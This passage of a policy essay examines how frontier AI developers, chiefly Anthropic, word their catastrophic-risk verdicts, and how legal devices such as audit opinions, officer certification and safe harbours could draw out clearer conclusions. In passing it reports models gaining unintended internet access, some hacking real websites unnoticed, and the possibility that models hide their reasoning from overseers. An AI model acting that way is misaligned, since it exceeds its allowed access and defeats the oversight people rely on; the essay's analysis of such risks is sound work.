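In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed the Responsible Scaling Policy on its Transparency Hub page about voluntary commitments, which mentioned no separate framework for legal compliance. In December, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published one, the Frontier Compliance Framework. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was calling this its framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy".

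The two documents cover different dangers. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the systemic risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice, so Anthropic probably wrote the framework with European regulators in mind too. The voluntary policy leaves out cyberattacks and manipulation but adds automated research.

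SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document, so breaking a promise in it would probably not by itself violate that rule. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

The plain meaning that Anthropic's voluntary policy gives "catastrophic risk" also affects how easily anyone could disprove a claim about that risk. A footnote in the policy, repeated in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but perhaps not under the footnote. Even after such an attack, Anthropic could therefore argue that its verdict of very low catastrophic risk had been correct.

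Anthropic's compliance framework has the clearest legal cause of all the changes to its documents, since the company says what the framework is for and published it just before SB 53 took effect. It shows that the law influenced where Anthropic makes binding promises, but not that the law made Anthropic's conclusions about risk vaguer.

### The verdicts in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of the policy also introduced the Risk Reports and their mandatory safety conclusions. Anthropic's experts draft each report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must share the report and the criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers'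 models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

This process makes it hard for the people who approve a verdict to claim later that they never heard the objections to it. A company that mainly wanted to avoid liability would have little reason to set up such a process.

The February report gave a verdict on each of four dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
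|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The body of the report, but not the summary, adds the caveat that the way AI speeds up its own development makes the risks difficult to analyse.

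These verdicts state a position but are not very precise. Anthropic did not attach a probability to "very low", which could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another. Even a catastrophe would not strictly refute the verdict, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

Reviewers can still challenge the reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported the "very low" verdict. It had significant objections to the rigour of the argument and to Anthropic's interpretation of some results. If Anthropic had written only that it could not rule out the danger, METR would have had much less to dispute.

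### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's repeated assessments of the risk from misaligned models show how its wording has changed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February for Claude Opus 4.6. For what appears to be Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 initially rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

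In August, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low". It repeated this assessment in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
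| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All models covered by the Risk Report | Low |
| After August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Over this period the verdicts became less reassuring but not clearly more hedged, since "low" is no vaguer than "very low". The series began after California had passed SB 53 and continued after the law took effect, so the law did not stop Anthropic from giving verdicts. Anthropic's plans to go public did not stop it either, although Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company's registration statement contained stark warnings.

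Anthropic's August verdict was "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic chose the higher level because it was less sure of those arguments. A reader can't tell from the word "low" alone whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less confident. A best estimate with a range would distinguish the two.

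### How the August report can be wrong

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its verdict on misalignment from a chain of numbered claims. For example, it claims that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, widespread but undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Other claims are more tentative, such as that catastrophic harm from widespread hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A limitations section lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may hide their reasoning and actions better than Anthropic believes.

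This wording is hedged but still falsifiable. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false. A researcher who caught a current model reliably concealing a complex plan would therefore undermine much of Anthropic's case.

Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is a better rating than "very low", but finds several of the arguments weak. One relies on Anthropic noticing if a model misbehaved. He points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in Anthropic's own evaluation, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. He still thought better of the reports than he had expected to, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to.

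The August report also corrected an earlier verdict. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that reviewers would have checked.

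Anthropic later used a model to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February report. It now says that the risk in February was low rather than very low. The correction must concern known weapons, because the February rating for novel weapons was already "low".

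This is a rare case in which a developer stated a safety conclusion and later found it too favourable. The discovery did not depend on anyone being harmed. Under SB 53, Anthropic could argue that its February conclusion was an honest error, and any dispute would probably be about whether a reasonable company would have checked the contractor platforms. If Anthropic had said in February only that it could not rule out misuse, it would have had nothing to correct, and readers would have learned less from the discovery.

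Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the misalignment section. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model called the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that it considered among the most informative about alignment, and reported that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but did not revise the section before publishing it. The Next Web does not say whether legal exposure came up in that debate.

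METR has since published two reviews of the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that they had seen only the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. When reviewing the section on automated research, METR had much more access to internal data.

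In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic could disagree about this because the threshold has a written definition. They would find it much harder to argue usefully over whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

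### Moving the line

A developer can keep its conclusions firm by changing the threshold it judges its models against. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might well have met the old threshold.

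Anthropic said the new definition better matched the danger it was worried about. That may be true, since "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. But the company redefined the threshold at about the time its models may have been crossing it, and a reader who saw only "threshold not met" would not know this. Mowshowitz says he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way around it.

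Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research in April and July. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, and readers had asked whether that meant the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it down. These changes made the definition more precise and harder to satisfy, which a count of cautious words would not show.

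### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings were Medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

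Under the new framework, OpenAI could no longer publish a rating of "Low" for a weak model. It can release a model rated "High" if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Releasing such a model therefore implies that OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient, even if the system card doesn't give an overall verdict as Anthropic's Risk Reports do.

OpenAI's statements that it cannot rule out a danger can affect its safeguards and release schedule. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about which safeguards such a statement required. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A company that used this wording only to protect itself from lawsuits would be unlikely to choose a version that delayed its own product.

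Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels", and Google reports whether a model has reached them. These reports make fairly firm statements about capability, but Google's promises about safeguards are weaker. In February 2025, Google revised the framework to say that its adoption of the recommended measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

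Safety documents have not all moved in the same direction. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. Anyone with the test set can check whether a model meets this rule, but the rule doesn't measure how much harm the answers that get through could do.

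The three largest American developers have all made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. Each first did so before SB 53 became law, although Anthropic gave competition a much larger role in version 3.0, after the law took effect.

### Twelve statements about biological weapons

The table below shows how 12 statements from system cards, launch announcements and risk reports describe the same danger. The sample is small and illustrative, not random, and it includes more statements from Anthropic and OpenAI than from other companies.

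A "verdict" places the model or its risk above or below some level. A "qualified verdict" does the same but adds a reservation about the conclusion itself. "No verdict" means the developer declined to say whether the model had crossed that level.

| Date | Model | What the developer concluded | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | "Negligible potential for catastrophic risk" at the time | Verdict |
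| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Low risk that its release would add to the danger of attacks | Verdict |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Low risk | Verdict |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Medium risk, since it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Verdict |
| February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Medium risk, but "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Qualified verdict |
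| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Had not reached the critical level | Verdict |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not clearly rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards | No verdict |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | No verdict |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Had not reached the critical level | Verdict |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Risk from known weapons very low but not negligible | Qualified verdict |
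| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High | No verdict |
| August 2026 | Models in the Risk Report (Anthropic) | May give significant uplift, but below the threshold for novel weapons | Qualified verdict |

All four statements from 2024 are verdicts, but only two of the eight from 2025 and 2026 are, both from Google. The change was well under way before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had each declined to give a verdict by July of that year, and OpenAI had used the phrase "definitive evidence" about biology seven months before using it about hacking in the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

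The statements address more than one question. Anthropic assessed what Claude Opus 4 could do, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it assessed how much risk remained with safeguards in place, and it reached a conclusion. Concluding that a well-guarded model is safe may be easier than determining exactly how much the same model could do without safeguards.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. "Treated as High" could count as a qualified verdict, since it tells readers which safeguards apply. The statement about Claude Opus 4 would then be the only complete refusal among the later statements, but they would still be less firm than those from 2024.

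### Why did the wording change?

One explanation for the more cautious wording is that the models became more capable, so the old verdicts would no longer have been accurate. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3 had "negligible" potential for catastrophe, but nobody could responsibly have written that about a leading model in 2026.

Developers also say their tests no longer give clear answers. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had said something similar about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Axios reported that by August, Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

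The invented ten-stage test shows why this leads to hedging. If a model never gets past stage three, the developer has some grounds to say that the model cannot do the real task, which is probably harder. If the model completes all ten stages, the developer loses that evidence but still cannot conclude that the model can do the real task, which may also require laboratory skills that the test left out. The developer then has to find a better test, run a trial with people, or admit that it does not know.

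This explanation fits the biology statements well, because companies gave firm verdicts while their models were weak and became uncertain as the models approached the danger threshold. It does not explain as well why Google remained firm. Google may have better evidence, a higher threshold or a different style.

Anthropic says it weakened its promises because of competition. The timing partly supports this, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all added conditions about competitors before SB 53 became law. But the explanation also benefits Anthropic, because it makes retreating from a demanding commitment look responsible. Nor can competition explain hedged conclusions, because a rival's behaviour may affect whether a developer should pause, but not whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

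The legal explanation is strongest for the compliance framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect suspiciously soon after SB 53, less than eight weeks later, but Anthropic had already moved its compliance with the law into a separate document. It therefore didn't need to weaken the policy's ambitious promises just to keep them from becoming enforceable under SB 53.

Anthropic may have had other laws in mind. A voluntary promise can still support a consumer or investor lawsuit, and a company that planned to sell shares had a reason to remove commitments it might break. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same rewrite introduced mandatory verdicts on catastrophic risk, which give investors more statements to challenge.

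Legal caution could also have affected individual sentences, but published documents do not show which phrases a lawyer changed or why. Anthropic's policy names the experts who draft a Risk Report and the officers who approve it, but does not mention the legal department. It lists compliance with legal obligations among the possible reasons for redactions. Lawyers may still have influenced the wording, since large companies normally have them check important publications.

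Broader measures of openness do not show whether safety documents have become more hedged either. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score how much AI companies disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. That decline also came before SB 53 took effect, and the researchers had changed their criteria between the two editions. The index measures disclosure rather than how firmly companies state their conclusions, so a company could score well by publishing every test result without ever saying whether its model was safe.

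None of this evidence separates the effect of legal liability from other causes. Successive drafts of a safety report, with the lawyers' comments, would be much more informative than the published versions. Companies rarely release such drafts, and much of the lawyers' advice would be privileged even in a lawsuit. But prosecutors may be able to obtain the drafts and the messages between the staff who wrote them, and the investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI could eventually make some of that material public.

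## How could rules draw out clear conclusions without punishing honest mistakes?

A rule can require developers to state a clear conclusion, so that silence also breaks the law. It can spare honest mistakes by penalising only developers that lied or were careless. Auditors, company executives and chemical manufacturers already work under rules with some of these features. Their experience suggests that compulsory conclusions are clear but can become uniformly reassuring or too pessimistic, depending on what the person who signs them stands to lose. The frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 include some of the same features, but mostly apply them to outside reviewers.

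### A verdict from a fixed list

After examining a company's accounts, American auditors must give one of three clearly defined opinions or issue a disclaimer. An unqualified opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion states that they are fair except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion states that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why, usually because evidence was missing.

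Rules could likewise require a frontier developer to choose between "below the danger threshold", "below it, except in one respect", "above it" and "we cannot tell". If the developer from the invented example had only its 20 attempts as evidence, the honest choice would probably be "we cannot tell". "We cannot rule out" would then become a formal disclaimer, and the developer would have to name the missing evidence, such as a trial with novices.

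A disclaimer must have a downside for the company, or cautious lawyers will always choose it. The SEC generally rejects annual accounts with anything other than an unqualified audit opinion, so a listed company has to fix the problem. An AI rule could require developers to use the safeguards for above-threshold models whenever they cannot tell whether their model is above the threshold.

In 2012, the SEC allowed a disclaimer that was easier to make. It required manufacturers to report whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but for the first two years they could answer "DRC conflict undeterminable". Most companies that filed reports in the first year could not establish where their minerals came from.

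A federal appeals court also held in 2014, and again in 2015, that part of that rule violated the First Amendment because it compelled some companies to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". A developer could make the same argument against a rule that forced it to call its own model dangerous. Such a rule would probably be easier to defend if developers gave their verdict to a regulator or could word it themselves.

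Audit opinions are nearly all alike. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank an unqualified opinion 14 days before the bank failed in March 2023. But auditors judge only whether the accounts are fair, and they do so by applying detailed accounting standards. No comparable standards exist for catastrophic risk. Until they do, a fixed list of verdicts could use each developer's published thresholds, though a developer could then get a better verdict by moving its thresholds.

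Standard wording can still have legal weight. In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled that the accounting firm BDO's routine statement that it had followed professional standards was too general to matter to investors. The court reversed itself in 2024, reasoning that investors would have cared a great deal if the statement had been missing.

### An officer's signature

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

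An executive could sign a similar certificate for a safety report, stating that the published conclusion was the company's real judgement and that the executive knew of no material evidence against it. The certificate would not guarantee that the model was safe, so a sincere mistake would not make it false. Executives who have to sign often ask subordinates to sign for their own parts of the report, which gives an engineer with doubts a formal occasion to raise them.

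The evidence on whether signatures make reports more credible is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no detectable reaction in share prices when executives of large American companies first certified their accounts in August 2002, but Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a small rise in the shares of bank holding companies. Proving what an executive knew is also hard. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty.

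An executive who fears liability may also insist on the vaguest possible report, because a statement like "We cannot rule out that the model could help" is very easy to certify. Requiring a signature therefore does little to make reports clearer unless another rule already requires a definite conclusion.

### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

California came close to adopting officer certification for AI in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version Senator Wiener introduced that February would have let a developer escape most of its duties by concluding that its model could not have certain hazardous capabilities. The developer would have had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury, which would have attached criminal liability directly to a stated safety conclusion.

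The exemption disappeared in June. Developers would instead have had to certify their compliance to a new state agency every year and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). Their safety protocols would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The penalty could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

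Opponents focused on the word "perjury", and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that this was wrong because perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state that something is true while knowing that it is false. Wiener likewise replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Some critics worried, more realistically, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

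The legislature replaced the penalty of perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubts that the change mattered much, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win. The most likely reason for the change was political, since the threat of prison gave opponents their most vivid argument and removing it weakened the bill only slightly. The episode suggests that a penalty can frighten people it does not cover, so a rule meant to encourage clear statements should explicitly exempt honest mistakes.

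Another drawback of using perjury law to get clear conclusions is that a literally true answer is not perjury under federal law, even if it misleads. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer who was under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. California courts take a similar approach. An executive worried about a perjury charge would therefore be safest with a half-truth, though civil laws against misleading statements do cover half-truths.

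The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement each year that included an assessment of the harm the model could cause. But amendments had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings expected this to mean less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries. The change also affected what a developer had to claim, since "reasonable assurance" called for a judgement about the model and "reasonable care" concerns only the developer's conduct.

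### Protection for honest statements

In 1998 many companies were reluctant to tell customers whether their computers would cope with the year 2000, because a wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. Under the Act, a company was liable in most private lawsuits for a false statement about the problem only if the other side proved by clear and convincing evidence that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy.

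The Act also protected companies that disclosed problems. If a company labelled a statement as a readiness disclosure, the other side generally could not use it in court to prove that the statement was true. A company could therefore warn that its billing system was likely to fail without giving customers evidence of a defect to use against it. An AI developer that publishes a worrying test result risks creating the same kind of evidence against itself, and SB 53's good-faith defence does not prevent that.

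Congress kept some accountability by excluding regulators' enforcement cases and statements in SEC filings from the 1998 Act's protections. It dealt with liability for the computer failures themselves in another law in 1999. It is hard to tell how much the 1998 Act increased disclosure, because the SEC was also telling listed companies to report on their readiness and worried customers were sending out questionnaires.

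Legal protection could remove the accountability that made a clear claim worth reading, depending on whom the law protects. Suppose a clear safety conclusion is worth $4 million to a developer, and a developer that is liable for a wrong one pays $100 million. Consider two honest developers, a careful one whose conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong and a careless one whose conclusion has a 30% chance.

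| Who is liable for a wrong conclusion | Careful developer's expected cost | Careless developer's expected cost | Who publishes a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5 million | $30 million | Neither |
| Everyone except the honest and careful | $0 | $30 million | Only the careful developer |
| Only liars | $0 | $0 | Both |

Under the middle rule, readers can infer from the conclusion that the developer was careful, which they can't do if only liars are liable. SB 53's defence resembles the middle rule, because the statement must be reasonable as well as honest. The 1998 Act was closer to the rule that holds only liars liable, though it kept liability for recklessness. The middle rule can work even if courts make some mistakes. If they wrongly blamed the careful developer in one case out of ten, the developer's expected cost would be $500,000, and it would still publish.

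The year 2000 problem also had a deadline. On 1 January 2000, customers could see whose systems worked, so a company that had given false reassurances would lose their trust even if nobody could sue it. A claim about catastrophic risk has no such date, so broad protection from lawsuits would remove more of the accountability for AI companies than it did for companies in 1998.

### Legal protection in return for oversight

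Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to be supervised by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. A body would certify a developer that met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

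A private body could require developers to state a safety conclusion, though Ball's proposal does not. It might refuse to certify a developer whose reports never said whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It could also rewrite its reporting rules much faster than a legislature. Ball favours private bodies partly because he doubts that traditional regulators can adapt quickly enough.

Ball limits the protection to tort claims, so it would not cover the conclusion itself, and a state could still sue over a deceptive report under other laws, such as consumer protection. But he says that if the private bodies also dealt with another harm, such as algorithmic bias, developers should get matching protection from liability for it. By the same reasoning, a body that required developers to publish safety conclusions should also protect them from consumer protection lawsuits over honest conclusions.

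The US already has a similar arrangement for anti-terrorism products. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can certify a product, which gives the seller a strong defence if people sue it after a terrorist attack. The seller loses that defence if it acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when giving the department information. An AI developer with a similar defence would have a lot to lose by lying to its certifier, even if the fine for lying were small.

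Developers may pick the most lenient body, so Ball proposes government oversight and safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, reject voluntary oversight altogether. They told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they want mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government. Ball's trade would also leave people whom a user harms with the model unable to sue the developer, and a clearer safety report would do little to make up for that.

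### Reviewers who publish their own conclusion

An outside reviewer can state a conclusion that the developer's lawyers might have deleted, as METR did when it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But reviewers also have lawyers, who might delete such conclusions too.

Experts may withhold their conclusions from the documents where a mistake would expose them to the most liability, as credit rating agencies did in 2010. Until then, the agencies were exempt from section 11 liability when a company quoted their ratings in a registration statement. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption that July, and the big agencies refused to let companies quote them, though they went on publishing ratings elsewhere. SEC rules required sellers of some asset-backed bonds to disclose the bonds' ratings, so that market froze until SEC staff, within days, allowed sellers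 to leave the ratings out.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank, which also made the agencies easier to sue in other ways. After the law passed, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. An agency with a fixed scale can't protect itself by being vague, but it can by being pessimistic, and AI reviewers might do the same.

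Reviewers also need methods. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal AI regulation that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including the audits and the evaluations of severe risk, rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". In the institute's view, the obligations that the blueprint presents as a list have to be met in sequence, and the early steps are missing. This is a serious problem for any rule that makes a release depend on a reviewer's approval. It matters less if the reviewer is allowed to answer "we cannot tell". METR's reviews also show that an outsider can already find weak arguments in a report without a settled method for measuring the risk.

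### Penalties for vagueness and for withheld conclusions

A law could also penalise vague wording directly. Since 1998 the SEC has required plain English in the risk factors and some other parts of a prospectus, and it discourages boilerplate. But a general ban on vague wording would be vague too, and it could punish developers who are truly uncertain. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule that developers must name, for each safety conclusion, a finding that would overturn it. The EU's Code of Practice already contains a similar provision for reports to the AI Office.

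Penalties for withholding a conclusion have been in use for longer. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The agency accused DuPont of withholding what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, including evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled in 2005, paying a $10.25 million penalty and agreeing to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

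If a similar law covered only conclusions that staff had written down, they might stop writing them down. The chemical rule partly avoids this because it depends on the information a company has. In the invented example, the run in which the model completed nine stages would trigger the duty to report even if nobody wrote a memo about it. This increases the legal risk of staying silent without increasing the risk of stating an honest conclusion. Staff could still avoid running the test, so the rule works best alongside one that requires testing.

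### What the federal bills contain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four others, contains versions of most of these devices. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte.

| Device | The July text of the FRONTIER Act |
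|---|---|
| Required verdict | Developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not in a fixed form. |
| Signature | The lead auditor and the outside verifier's lead partner sign their reports. The reporting rules do not require a signature from the developer's executives. |
| Protection for honest statements | The ban covers only knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions, with an exemption for good faith and reasonableness. |
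| Legal protection for accepting oversight | The verifier receives it, not the developer. |
| Independent conclusion | A licensed verifier assesses the largest developers at least every six months. They must publish a redacted copy. |
| Penalty for vagueness or withholding | Nothing on vagueness. The ban on false impressions would cover many half-truths in the developer's report. |

The ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's. It applies only to the transparency report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model, so it would not cover an interview. But the penalty could be much larger, because the maximum is $1 million per violation and each day a violation continues counts separately. If leaving a false report online counts as continuing, the penalty could reach $30 million after 30 days, which gives the developer a good reason to correct the report quickly.

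The most important verdict would come from the verifier, which decides whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such a verdict would be hard to disprove, because a verifier that expected enormous benefits could accept almost any risk. The rule on updates is better. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days.

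Only victims of death or serious injury could sue a verifier over a catastrophe, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The limits on lawsuits would spare verifiers the liability that made the rating agencies withdraw, but the licence exception would reward them for reporting every possible problem.

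Fathom (2026), a group Ball was affiliated with when he wrote his proposal, welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Unlike his proposal, the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers, and verification does not protect them from lawsuits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verifiers, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This kind of licensing system forces the regulator to decide whether to approve the model. Whether the public learns the reasons for the decision would depend on what the regulator publishes.

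The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards. One of its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could weaken the incentive to hedge, because a developer would owe the same damages for the harm whether its report was clear or vague.

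Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster on outside review. Its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### A paragraph rewritten

The devices are easier to judge with a specific text. Suppose the developer from the invented example has drafted this paragraph:

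> Our testing found that the model may give some help with aspects of dangerous biological work. We found no evidence that it significantly helps novices, but we cannot rule out that it could contribute to harm in some circumstances. We have put appropriate safeguards in place and continue to monitor the situation.

Almost nothing that happens later could show this to be wrong. Now suppose the developer runs a trial in which 100 novices attempt the ten-stage task with the model and 100 attempt it without. Nobody in either group finishes. The developer could then write:

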